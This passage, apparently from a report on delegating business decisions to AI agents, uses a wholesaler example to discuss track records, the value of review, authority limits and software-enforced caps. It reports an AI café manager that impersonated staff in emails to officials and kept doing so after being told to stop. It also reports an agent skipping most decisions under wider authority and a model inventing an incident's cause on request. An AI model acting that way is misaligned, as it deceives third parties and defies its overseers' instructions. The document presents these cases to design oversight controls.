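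GPT-5.6 averaged 46.1 league points a season when it only coached, 58.1 when it could also buy players, and 46.8 under full management. The drop from 58.1 to 46.8 is unlikely to be luck, because the agent played the same 32 simulated seasons at both levels. Under full management it had started to skip decisions, taking no action at 57.9% of its opportunities, compared with 1.1% when it could only coach and buy players.

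The agent made no invalid moves at either level, so an alarm for forbidden or malformed actions would not have gone off. The other three models in the comparison kept or improved their advantage over a simple reference policy when they moved from coaching to full management. Wider authority therefore doesn't always make an agent worse, but a firm can't tell whether it will from the agent's performance in the narrower job. At the wholesaler, an agent that reorders well might stop chasing late deliveries once it also has contracts to negotiate. The manager should count the orders the agent failed to place as well as the bad ones it placed.

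### Advice at three levels

An agent might still give good strategic advice even if it can't run a company. Ozturk Birim and colleagues, whose study found that clearing up ambiguities improved advice at every level, also compared the levels with each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered ten scenarios at each level, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. Strategic answers scored higher than operational ones for respecting the scenario's constraints and for how far an experienced executive would agree with them. Operational answers scored higher for being easy to act on. (One passage in the paper reverses the first result, but its statistical comparisons support this version.)

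The grader judged how convincing the answers were, and nobody carried out the advice, so the results don't show that AI is better at strategy than at operations. A strategic question often has several defensible answers, so a well-argued one can score highly even if it would turn out badly. The grader was also imprecise. It ranked answers much as a panel of managers did, but on a five-point scale, only 57.5% of its scores were within one point of the panel's average.

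In the study, when experts cleared up ambiguities in the instructions, the advice's score for respecting constraints rose from 3.15 to 4.53, but its score for being easy to act on hardly changed. A manager therefore could not have told whether the advice relied on guesses or facts by how practical it sounded.

The researchers also tested four models for *sycophancy*, the tendency to go along with a user's mistakes. They told the models that a product meant to relieve loneliness worldwide would achieve "broad market adoption" with 100 users in its first month. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 accepted this absurd target, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5 objected. When the models were told to invent the cause of an incident for a customer report, only DeepSeek complied. Each type of flaw appeared in just one scenario, and newer models may behave differently. Still, it's a concern that most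 models missed the bad goal, because strategic decisions involve setting goals.

A firm can run its own version of this test cheaply. For example, the wholesaler could ask its agent to plan the closure of all three warehouses while keeping same-day delivery from them. If the agent produces a polished timetable instead of pointing out the contradiction, the board should not rely on it to question the board's assumptions.

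### A real shop and a real café

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that worked on Project Vend, an AI-run vending machine, has since given agents larger businesses to run. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hours, and hired the staff (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

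The agent did a lot of competent work and the shop made sales, but by August the shop had not made a profit. The agent had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. It gave warnings and arranged extra training for months, but recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to look up its own policy and assess the employee. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Headlines about an AI firing a worker therefore overstated the agent's independence.

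The latest accounts, from September, are mixed. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) links to an SFGate reporter's story about visiting the shop, under a headline that mentions a lack of customers and fast-growing losses. Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, also reports losses but says the employees are satisfied. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing Andon Labs. If that is right, the company has less reason to care about profit than an ordinary shopkeeper does.

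In Stockholm, Andon Labs put Mona, an agent powered by Google's Gemini, in charge of a café staffed by human baristas. Mona handled hiring and stock, and Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported sales of more than $5,700 in the first few weeks. But Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reported that in June, a screen on the café's wall showed a balance of 18,486 kronor, down from 300,000 (about $28,000) less than three months earlier. The balance doesn't separate the one-off costs of opening the café from losses on running it.

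Many of the agent's mistakes were operational. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how the agent ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, which came to include 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Ordering is a routine task, but the agent lacked facts about the kitchen that any employee could see.

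More seriously, the agent posed as Andon Labs employees in emails to the alcohol licensing department, reasoning that officials would answer a human name faster. After people told it to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name. Unlike the problem with the eggs, this did not come from a gap in its knowledge. It also happened in ordinary correspondence, which a firm might easily have classed as low-risk.

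The experiments covered only two businesses, and nobody ran a matching shop or café with a human manager for comparison, although many people also lose money on new shops. The experiments can reveal kinds of failure that a simulation's designers might not think to include, but they can't establish how often an AI manager would fail.

### Predicting outcomes and choosing projects

Some of the best evidence that AI systems could help with strategy comes from forecasting. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best forecasting bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with 20 points in spring 2025.

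Models have done less well at choosing what to work on. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it. A model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs, so the lowest scorer may not be worse than chance. But the newer models showed no sign of improvement on this test, even though they are stronger at many other tasks.

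These results are compatible because the tasks differ. A forecasting question has fixed wording, a deadline and an answer that anyone can check. Someone choosing between proposals has to judge what is worth doing, and testers can only compare that judgement with expert opinion, which may be wrong. Strategic decisions need both forecasting and judgement. The wholesaler could reasonably ask a well-tested agent how likely the marketplace is to raise its fees by a fifth within two years. It has much less reason to trust the agent's view that the firm should sell through a marketplace rather than run warehouses.

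Neither test involved running a company, and results from a team of the ten best bots may not hold for a single agent at a wholesaler. Such results could justify giving an agent a larger part in preparing strategic decisions, but not letting it make them.

### What a clean record proves

A firm's own records are better evidence than any of these tests, if it has enough of them. Suppose an agent makes a mistake with probability $p$ on each decision, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ decisions in a row without a mistake is $(1-p)^n$. If that chance is below 5%, a clean record would be surprising, so the firm can rule out that value of $p$ with 95% confidence. The highest error rate it can't rule out is the solution of

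$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing that an agent's error rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 clean decisions, or a month at 100 a day. Showing that it is below even 10% takes 30, or seven and a half years at four strategic decisions a year. The table applies the rule to the wholesaler, with an assumed four strategic decisions a year in the last row.

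| Type of decision | Number a year | Time to show under 10% | Time to show under 1% | Time to show under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock reorders | 10,400 | About a day | A week and a half | 15 weeks |
| Supplier contracts | 30 | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |
| Strategic decisions | 4 | 7.5 years | 75 years | 750 years |

The approximation is poor for very small numbers, but even with the exact formula, the true error rate could be as high as 53% after a year of four strategic decisions with no errors.

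Even these times are optimistic, because only decisions that someone has checked count towards $n$. If the manager checks one reorder in twenty, 3,000 checked orders will take nearly six years instead of 15 weeks. Reviewers also miss mistakes, and if they catch only half, the bound doubles to $6/n$. A strategic decision can't count as clean until its results are known, which may take years.

The decisions also have to be independent. Two hundred orders placed from the same outdated price list are closer to one test than to two hundred. A long run of napkin orders is weak evidence of how the agent would handle orders for commercial freezers. The wholesaler would learn more from fewer orders that covered different suppliers, seasons and price changes.

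An agent that has made one error can still show an error rate below 0.1%, but it needs about 4,700 decisions instead of 3,000, because the upper bound on its error rate rises from about $3/n$ to $4.7/n$. The rule counts all errors equally, so a firm should count minor slips separately from mistakes that could do serious harm.

### Why a new model or market restarts the count

A clean record applies to a particular agent, including its harness and tools, doing a particular job. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both ran the software company worse with their makers' own coding harnesses than with a simple one. Zang found that similar harnesses improved two DeepSeek models' performance as football managers. A firm therefore won't know whether a change of harness will help or hurt at a given job until it tests the change.

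A change in the market has the same effect, even if the agent stays the same. The $3/n$ rule applies only if future decisions resemble past ones. In the lending simulation, dozens of quiet months provided no evidence of how the agents would cope with a downturn. Similarly, the wholesaler's agent might place 3,000 good orders while prices are stable, then buy badly when a shortage doubles the price of glass.

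A full restart does waste evidence, because a new version of a model usually has a lot in common with the old one. A statistician could give the old record partial credit, but nobody has a reliable way to decide how much. The jump in profits from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 also suggests that successive versions can behave very differently. That change was an improvement, but it could have made results worse.

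Replaying old decisions is usually a better way to save time. The wholesaler can give the new model the stock records from its last 3,000 reorders and compare the model's choices with the stock the firm turned out to need. This can expose many errors before the model spends any money. For contracts, the agent can draft terms alongside the manager for a few months without sending them. Replays can't show how a supplier would have reacted to a different offer, so the firm still needs to check the agent's live decisions for a while, though it can start that period with more confidence.

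Replays don't help much with strategic decisions. The wholesaler has few past cases, and it doesn't know what would have happened if it had closed its warehouses five years ago. It also can't wait seven and a half years for a live record when AI companies replace their models within months. In practice, no agent's track record will be long enough to justify strategic authority by itself.

### Widening, expiring and withdrawing authority

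The wholesaler could use this arithmetic to expand its agent's authority over reorders. At first, the agent proposes every order and the manager approves it. The firm decides in advance to require 3,000 checked orders without a serious mistake, because a manager who can stop counting whenever the record looks good will sometimes stop after a lucky streak. If the agent meets that standard after 15 weeks, it can place orders of up to $2,000 alone, while someone continues to check a sample.

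Each time the firm extends the agent's authority, it should change only one thing, such as the maximum amount, the range of products or the share of orders that people check, because it would struggle to tell which of several changes had caused a problem. If it raises the limit to $5,000, it needs to count the larger orders separately, which will take longer because there are fewer of them. Before each step, it should also ask whether it could tolerate the errors that the record hasn't ruled out. An error rate of 0.1%, for example, would still mean about ten bad reorders a year.

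An agent's authority should expire unless someone renews it. The wholesaler could grant it for six months to a specific model version, harness and set of tools. It would lapse early if the model, harness or tools changed, or if conditions moved outside the range covered by the agent's record, such as when a supplier's prices rose by more than a fifth. The agent would then go back to proposing orders for approval, so the wholesaler could keep restocking while running replays and starting a new count.

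Withdrawing authority should take much less evidence than granting it. Suppose an agent that qualified with an error rate below 0.1% makes two serious mistakes in one week of 200 orders. If its true error rate were still 0.1%, the chance of two or more mistakes in a week would be less than 2%. The manager should suspend its authority over reorders at once, without waiting to find out whether the mistakes were bad luck. Going back to reviewing every order would take up most of the manager's week, but a false alarm would still do much less harm than letting a faulty agent continue.

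Some behaviour, such as impersonating a colleague or repeating a forbidden action, should end an agent's authority the first time it happens, whatever the agent's error rate. The Stockholm agent did both, and ordering coffee well would not have made its emails to officials more trustworthy. In such a case, the firm should remove the agent's ability to send outside emails, since another instruction may also fail. Any employee on duty should be able to suspend an agent's authority, but only the person responsible for that type of decision should be able to restore it.

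## Calculating how much review a decision is worth

Suppose the wholesaler knows from its records that the agent gets one reorder in a hundred wrong. To decide whether someone should approve every reorder, the firm also needs to know how many of the bad orders a reviewer would notice, how much money it would permanently lose on the others, and what the reviewer's time is worth.

### The basic rule

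Let *p* be the chance that a proposal is wrong, and *U* the part of the resulting loss that the firm could not recover afterwards. If the agent acts alone, the firm loses *pU* on average. Now suppose a reviewer looks at each proposal first and catches a share *d* of the errors, at a cost *c* in staff time and delay. The firm pays *c* every time, and still loses *p*(1 − *d*)*U* on average from the errors the reviewer misses. Prior approval is therefore the cheaper arrangement when

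$$c + p(1-d)U < pU, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p \times d \times U > c.$$

*U* counts only the loss that the firm couldn't recover by checking later. If a mistaken order costs $500 and the firm recovers $200 by returning the goods, *U* is $300. But if nobody would notice the mistake, *U* is the full $500.

Several recent papers use versions of this rule. The simplest, in *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), assumes that the reviewer catches every fault. Review is then worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss the fault would cause. A 30% chance of a fault justifies a review that costs 20% of that loss, but not one that costs 40%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) instead uses the chance that an item is wrong after review, which can include mistakes the reviewer introduced.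 If 2% of items are wrong after review, then reviewing the output of software with a 1% error rate adds errors and isn't worthwhile even if the review is free.

### The wholesaler's figures

The inputs in this table are illustrative, and a real firm would need its own.

| | Stock order | Supplier contract | Closing the warehouses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of error (*p*) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Share of errors caught (*d*) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
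| Unrecoverable loss (*U*) | $300 | $200,000 | $5 million |
| Loss that approval prevents (*p* × *d* × *U*) | $2.40 | $5,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost of review and delay (*c*) | $5 | $1,500 | $40,000 |
| Result | Check a sample later | Approve first | Approve first |

Reviewing a stock order costs $5, which is ten minutes of someone's time at $30 an hour. Reviewing all 10,400 orders a year would cost $52,000 and prevent about $25,000 of losses. Even a perfect reviewer would prevent only $3 of losses per order, so training the reviewer wouldn't make it worth reviewing every order.

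In this example, the directors catch only a fifth of bad warehouse plans, because the plans depend on forecasts that are hard to check. Catching two fifths would prevent another $300,000 of losses on average. If an independent survey of customers, for example, would help the directors catch that many, the firm could reasonably spend much of the $300,000 on it.

Under the same rule, with the other inputs fixed, requiring approval for a stock order is worth its cost when the unrecoverable loss exceeds $625 or the agent's error rate exceeds about 2%. The error-rate threshold rises to 21% for an order that could lose only $30 and falls to 0.2% for one that could lose $3,000. An agent that asks for help whenever its confidence falls below 95% would therefore ask too often about small orders and too rarely about large ones.

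Actions can also be checked without a person's approval. *CASEL* (2026), a method for controlling agents' use of tools, estimates the chance and consequence of a failure before each action, and accounts for how reversible the action is. It then chooses whether to run the action, verify it, try it in an isolated copy of the system, ask the user to clarify, request approval, or decline to act. At the wholesaler, a program that compares each order with last year's might catch half of the errors for a cent per order. It would prevent an average of $1.50 in losses per order, so it would be worth running on every order even though human approval isn't.

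### Why a sample is still worth checking

Checking one in twenty stock orders later may be worthwhile even if approving a single order isn't worth $5. The basic rule treats each order separately, but an agent's errors often have a common cause.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models the value of review by assuming that each unreviewed action does more harm as the share of unreviewed actions grows, because agents build on earlier work that nobody checked. Without that effect, a firm should review either everything or nothing. The effect can make some review worthwhile even when the harm from a single action is below the cost of reviewing it. In one example, the harm is a third of the review cost and the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. The paper presents this as a conceptual model and does not estimate how fast errors spread, so a firm shouldn't copy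 the one-fifth figure.

The wholesaler's calculation is simpler. Checking ten of its two hundred weekly orders costs $2,600 a year. The poor stock setting described earlier would cost $416,000 if it lasted a year, but only $8,000 if the checks exposed it within a week. The $408,000 saved would justify the checks even if such a fault arose only once in 150 years.

The same figures support prior approval for changes to the stock settings themselves. Suppose 2% of proposed changes contain this fault, a reviewer would catch half of them, and each review costs $50. If a fault would run for a year, approval prevents an average of $4,160 in losses per change. Even if the weekly sample limits the damage to $8,000, approval prevents an average of $80 in losses, still more than the $50 review cost.

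### Estimating the inputs

The firm can estimate *p*, or at least an upper limit for it, from the agent's record of checked decisions. To estimate *d*, it can give reviewers old proposals with known faults and count how many of the faults they find, although people may look harder during a test than in their normal work. Past mistakes are the best guide to *U*. For each one, the firm adds up what it paid, including for the time spent fixing the mistake, and subtracts refunds and resale value.

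Most of these estimates will be rough, so it is worth checking how wrong they would have to be to change the answer. If any one of the three inputs for the supplier contract were half as large, approval would still prevent $2,500 of losses at a cost of $1,500. If two of them were half as large, it would prevent only $1,250, which is less than it costs.

The cost of review is easy to underestimate because a busy reviewer also delays other work. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, used queueing theory to study teams that check AI output. In their model, average waiting time is proportional to

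$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the team's capacity in use, if the average length and variability of the tasks stay the same. This factor is 1 when the team is half busy, 4 at 80%, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. Adding a few approvals to a nearly full schedule can therefore delay everything else the team does. Bartolucci and Vivo conclude that congested reviewers have good reason to check fewer items and spend less time on each, although errors that slip through can come back later as extra work.

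Their model also assumes that each additional hour of review catches fewer errors than the one before, and that review alone may never catch some of them. The firm therefore has to decide whether to review a decision and for how long. For the supplier contract, if another hour would raise the share of errors caught from 50% to 52%, it would prevent $200 of losses, so it would not be worth paying a lawyer $300 for that hour.

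### The cost of refusing good proposals

So far, the reviewer's only mistake has been to miss errors. Reviewers also refuse good proposals, and *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) includes both misses and false alarms in its rule for sending cases to a person. If a reviewer refuses a share *f* of good proposals, and each refusal forgoes a gain *G*, prior approval pays when

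$$p \times d \times U > c + (1-p) \times f \times G.$$

If the wholesaler's reviewer wrongly refuses one good contract in ten, and each would have saved the firm $20,000, the refusals cost an average of $1,900 per contract reviewed. Adding $1,500 for the review brings the total to $3,400, which is still less than the $5,000 of losses that approval prevents. If each good contract would have saved $40,000, the total would rise to $5,300, and requiring approval would cost more than it saved.

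*G* is the gain over whatever the firm would do instead. If the agent can revise a refused contract and resubmit it the next day, the firm loses very little from a wrong refusal. If the supplier has sold its stock to someone else by then, the firm may lose the whole gain.

### Choosing what to review first

When reviewers don't have time for every proposal that deserves review, they should start with those where review prevents the most loss per dollar spent on it. That figure is *p* × *d* × *U* divided by *c*, or $7.50 for the warehouse closure, $3.33 for a contract and $0.48 for a stock order.

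Ranking items by the value of reviewing them can give a different order from ranking them by risk, because a reviewer may be unable to do much about a risky item. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the difference on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half the answers were wrong, and there was capacity to review a fifth of the total. One queue ranked answers by risk alone, and the other also considered how easily someone could correct them and how serious an error would be. Both queues contained about 40% of the wrong answers, but about 102 of the errors in the combined queue could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with 43 in the risk-only queue.

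The researchers had planted the errors and used fixed rules, not human reviewers, to determine which ones were correctable. The combined queue also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because they were often hard to correct. That would be a bigger drawback for an agent's actions than for written answers, because a manager can block a suspicious payment without knowing the correct one, but the test's main measure counted only corrections.

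### Adding more reviewers

Companies often respond to important decisions by requiring more signatures. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyzes when this helps. In its model of a hierarchy, each level sees only the proposals that the level below approved, and a proposal goes ahead only if every level approves it. Each extra level stops more bad proposals, but also more good ones.

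For example, suppose each reviewer passes 90% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones, and judges independently of the others. The table gives the average yield per proposal, before subtracting the cost of the reviews, for two sets of proposals.

| Reviewers in series | 95% of proposals good; gain 1, loss 1 | 50% of proposals good; gain 1, loss 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | −2.00 |
| One | 0.84 | −0.30 |
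| Two | 0.765 | 0.18 |
| Three | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Four | 0.62 | 0.31 |

With one reviewer and mostly good proposals, the yield is 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.84. The reviewer prevents 0.035 of losses but rejects good proposals that would have earned 0.095, so the firm would do better with no review, even if reviewers worked for free. Sah and Stiglitz write that for an extremely good set of proposals "any scrutiny is entirely undesirable". When half the proposals are bad and a bad one costs five times what a good one earns, the firm loses money with one reviewer but makes a profit with two.

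The benefit of adding reviewers shrinks quickly. In the second example, if each review costs 0.05, a third reviewer is worth having but a fourth is not. Sah and Stiglitz conclude more generally that the best number of review levels falls as proposals improve or reviews become more expensive.

Reviewing in series saves effort, because in the second example only 60% of proposals reach the second reviewer. But it is slow, since each reviewer waits for the one before. A committee that requires unanimity accepts the same proposals, and its members can work at the same time, but every member has to read every proposal.

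### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

These results assume that reviewers make their mistakes independently. If the second reviewer always reaches the same verdict as the first, two reviewers pass 90% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones, just as one does. The yield in the second example then stays at −0.30 instead of rising to 0.18, and the firm pays for an extra review.

Partial overlap can also remove much of the benefit. If the second reviewer passes 60% of the bad proposals that got past the first and 95% of the good ones, the yield is about −0.02. Two signatures would still be better than one, but the firm would not make a profit.

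Overlapping errors are a serious problem when the reviewers are AI models. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on whether claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers were correct. They estimated the correlation between the models' errors, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. For repeated runs of the same model, the median correlation was 1.00, and taking a majority of three votes hardly helped. Openly available models from different families still had average correlations of about 0.6.

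A firm that asks a second copy of its purchasing model to check the first therefore gets little more than one opinion. A different model should help more, but the firm should measure how often the two models make the same mistakes on its own cases. Li and Hai did not test people, but two managers who read the same agent's summary could easily share a mistake too. It might help if one of them worked from the supplier's original documents instead.

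### Two models of scarce review effort

Two recent models try to turn such calculations into a continuing policy. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, looks for the least oversight that keeps a system's output above a quality target. If an agent gets a share *s* of its work right before correction, and reviewers catch a share *d* of the errors they see, the fraction of work they must review is at least

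$$\frac{\text{target} - s}{(1-s) \times d}.$$

In Azevedo's example, the agent is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of errors and the target is 80%, so they must review at least 85% of the work. The formula can also show that a target is impossible to reach through review alone. The wholesaler's contracts are right 95% of the time and its reviewer catches half of the errors. Reviewing 80% of contracts would raise the share that are right to 97%, and reviewing all of them would raise it only to 97.5%. To reach 98%, the firm would need a better reviewer or a better agent.

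Azevedo also warns of *masking*, in which reviewers' corrections make an agent look more capable than it is. If an agent is right two thirds of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, 90% of the finished work is right. A manager who saw only the finished work might cancel the reviews that made it good. The wholesaler should therefore judge its agent on its proposals before reviewers correct them.

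Azevedo's formula for how much work to delegate under oversight is harder to apply. It assigns the most work to an agent that is right about 75% of the time, and less than a third as much to one that is right 99% of the time. Azevedo attributes this to reviewers seldom finding errors in very strong work. That justifies spending less time reviewing a nearly perfect agent's work, but not giving the agent less to do. The formula also has no term for the size of a loss, so it would treat napkin orders and bank transfers alike if the agent performed equally well on both.

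The model assumes that every outcome is either right or wrong, that reviewers catch a fixed share of errors, that the parts of the system fail independently, and that agents don't change their behaviour to get past reviewers. Azevedo tested it on simulations and a reconstructed software project, not on a working company.

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) treats an AI's authority as a matter of degree. The organization takes a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and the result of an independently validated process, and changes the weights as evidence arrives. For example, if the wholesaler's agent recommends 1,000 cases, its old reorder formula gives 600, and the agent has a weight of a quarter, the wholesaler orders 700.

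The weight depends partly on Dixon's measure *Belief-at-Risk*, which multiplies the uncertainty about current conditions by the expected loss under those conditions. The measure increases if the organization's beliefs have recently changed sharply. A higher value raises the penalty for relying on the AI. The policy also accounts for the cost of intervening and the effect on later decisions. It gives no weight to the AI's stated confidence unless the underlying evidence changes too.

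Dixon compared this policy with five simpler ones in simulated financial markets. It scored best when the AI was unstable, improving or consistently good. When the AI was persistently poor, a simple rule that pulled decisions back towards the validated process did slightly better. However, the score favoured Dixon's policy because it penalized many of the risks and costs that the policy was designed to limit. On risk-adjusted investment returns, the policy only tied for the best average rank.

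In a separate set of simulations, Dixon's policy turned an average annual loss of 2.5% into a gain of 5.6% when the AI became unreliable. When the AI was excellent, the policy reduced annual returns from 8.9% to 6.1%. A firm would have to decide whether the protection was worth the lower returns.

To use Dixon's policy, a firm needs a list of possible conditions, the loss in each, and the chances of moving from one to another. It also needs two recommendations that it can sensibly average. Averaging works for quantities of stock or money, but not for a choice such as whether to sign a contract. Even when a compromise is possible, such as closing one of the wholesaler's three warehouses, it may be worse than either of the two good plans it combines.

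### When nobody knows the inputs

For strategic decisions, a firm rarely has a good estimate of *p* or *U*. Suppose the wholesaler's managers think the closure plan has a 5% to 60% chance of being wrong, that the directors would catch 5% to 40% of bad plans, and that the loss would be $1 million to $20 million. Requiring the directors' approval could then prevent anything from $2,500 to $4.8 million of losses. Since the review costs $40,000, the managers can't tell from these ranges whether it is worth doing.

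Managers can more usefully start with the cost of a review and work out how likely an error must be to justify it. If the directors catch a fifth of bad plans and a bad plan loses $5 million, a $40,000 review pays whenever the chance that a plan is bad exceeds 4%. The managers then only need to ask whether they have good evidence that the chance is below 4%, and an agent's handful of past strategic decisions isn't enough to show that. The agent shouldn't supply the estimate, because a low enough figure would exempt its own plan from review.

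Working backwards is less reassuring once it includes the cost of refusing good plans. Suppose a good closure plan would earn $2 million and the directors would wrongly refuse 30% of such plans. With the figures in the wholesaler's table, the refusals would cost $420,000 on average, more than the $300,000 of losses that requiring approval prevents. By this arithmetic, the agent should close the warehouses without asking. If the directors refused only 10% of good plans, requiring approval would easily pay for itself. Whether the directors had any say would therefore depend on a guess about how often they refuse good plans, and nobody can check that guess.

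Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, suggests that a hierarchy with many levels may reject very good innovative projects, because the returns on such projects vary widely and even experts have few similar cases to judge them by. Xerox saw a market for photocopying that nearly all the other major office equipment companies missed. Two economics journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's famous paper on pricing options before one of them accepted it. Sah presents the claim about hierarchies as a conjecture, and these examples leave out the bad ideas that reviewers rightly stopped. Still, they suggest that a firm should spend money on better evidence about an unfamiliar plan before it adds another person who can veto it.

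Averages can also hide the possibility of ruin. The basic rule treats a 1% chance of losing $5 million the same as a certain loss of $50,000, because their average cost is equal, even though the first could bankrupt the wholesaler if it has only $3 million in reserves. For losses that the firm couldn't survive, its owners need to decide what chance of failure they will accept, whatever the average cost.

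Even with perfect forecasts, the managers might disagree about *U*. An owner who wants to retire soon may count only the money lost if the closure goes badly. A manager who wants the firm to remain a local employer would count the warehouse jobs as a loss even if profits rose. They would enter different figures for the same plan, and they could not settle which to use by collecting more data about the marketplace.

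## Setting limits on what an agent may decide alone

Since the wholesaler can't work out the value of review separately for each of two hundred orders a week, it can do so once and use the result to set an authority limit. With the earlier figures, it is worth having the manager approve a stock order before it is placed if a mistake would permanently lose the firm more than $625. If a mistaken order typically costs 30% of its value in return fees and markdowns, an order of about $2,100 would lose that much, so a limit of $2,000 is reasonable. If one order in ten is larger than that, the manager approves twenty a week, which takes a little over three hours instead of thirty-three.

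### Roles and amounts

Large organizations already set limits like this for employees, usually in a *delegation-of-authority matrix*, a table showing the largest amount each role may approve for each type of decision. A buyer might approve up to $5,000, a department head up to $50,000 and a finance director up to $500,000. Anything above a person's limit goes to the next person up. A matrix suits operational and tactical decisions because they come up often enough for someone to foresee them, and most involve an amount of money.

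The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rulebook, has two main thresholds, both of which rose in October 2025. An authorized employee can spend up to $15,000, the *micro-purchase threshold*, without competing quotes if the price seems reasonable. For purchases above that and up to $350,000, the *simplified acquisition threshold*, officials seek competition through a shortened procedure. Larger purchases generally need a fuller one. The micro-purchase threshold is only $2,000 for construction work covered by federal wage rules. Contracting officers also have personal limits, written on their certificates of appointment. Purchasing software can apply these rules by looking up an order's type and total price, asking for quotes when required, and checking that the approver's certificate covers the amount. Buyers may not split a purchase to stay under a threshold, but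 software can detect splitting only by looking at several orders together.

Banks give each loan officer a lending limit, which often depends on the borrower's credit rating and collateral, and send larger loans to a senior officer or a committee. US law also generally bars a national bank from lending one borrower more than 15% of its capital and surplus, or 25% if easily sold collateral fully secures the amount above 15%. A bank with $100 million in capital and surplus could therefore lend one borrower up to $15 million without such collateral, whoever approves the loan. Before releasing money, the bank's software can add the new loan to what the borrower already owes and compare the total with the officer's limit and the legal limit.

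Sending a decision upwards can lose information. In *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use* (2009), Liberti and Mian studied loan applications at a bank in Argentina. The further up the hierarchy the approver was from the officer who gathered the information, the less the decision reflected subjective judgements, such as the officer's impression of the borrower's management. So when the wholesaler's agent escalates an order, it should attach the supplier's messages and the stock figures as well as the price.

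*Separation of duties* limits what one person can do, whatever the amount of money involved. One employee orders the goods, another confirms that they arrived, and a third pays, so nobody can invent an order and pay for it alone. Before paying, the third employee compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice in what accountants call a three-way match.

The wholesaler's agent places orders through the payment system, so it does two of these jobs. The firm could remove the agent's access to payments and have a simple program release money only when the three documents agree on supplier, quantity and price. Neither the agent nor the program could change a supplier's bank details. A forged email with new details would then have to fool an accounts clerk, who phones the supplier before changing anything. Giving the payment job to a second copy of the same AI model would offer much less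 protection, since copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes.

### Putting the limit outside the agent

An agent instructed never to spend more than $2,000 can still do so if it misreads the price or forgets the instruction. IMDA therefore recommends fixed limits that software enforces over limits written into prompts, especially for riskier actions. At the wholesaler, this could work in four steps:

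1. The agent submits a request that names the item, quantity and supplier.
2. A separate program looks up the contract price, adds freight, and checks that the supplier is on the approved list. It ignores any total the agent supplies, because an agent that misread the price would also misjudge whether it needed approval.
3. The program compares the amount, the quantity and the number of orders that day with the limits.
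4. It issues a numbered purchase order, holds the request for the right approver, or rejects it.

The agent never has the password for issuing purchase orders. It can still email suppliers, and one might treat "please send 4,000 cases" as an order. The firm should tell its suppliers in writing that it accepts bills only for numbered purchase orders.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company whose case IMDA describes, applies a similar design to its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues the agent a digital credential that specifies which employees' records it may use, the caps on expense claims, and a ceiling for the bank transfer, set at total base salary plus a margin. A protected area of the hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent sees reference numbers in place of salaries and bank details, so a malicious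 message can't trick it into revealing that data. The credential covers one payroll cycle, so someone has to set the ceiling every month.

Limits on types of action are harder to write than limits on amounts. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, lets a developer approve a type of command once and then stops asking. But a command that fetches a web page can also include a second instruction that writes a file, and a program that checked only the start of the command would allow both. CodeBuddy checks for such additions and asks again. The wholesaler has the same problem if its limits depend on how the agent labels an order, since the agent could label an espresso machine "kitchen supplies". The program should take the category from the firm's catalogue instead.

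IMDA also advises that people shouldn't be able to give an agent wider permissions than they have themselves. If the purchasing manager can sign for $10,000, the manager shouldn't be able to let the agent spend $15,000. Before relying on these limits, the firm can test them by having the agent request an order for $2,001 and another from an unapproved supplier.

### Why limits are usually caps

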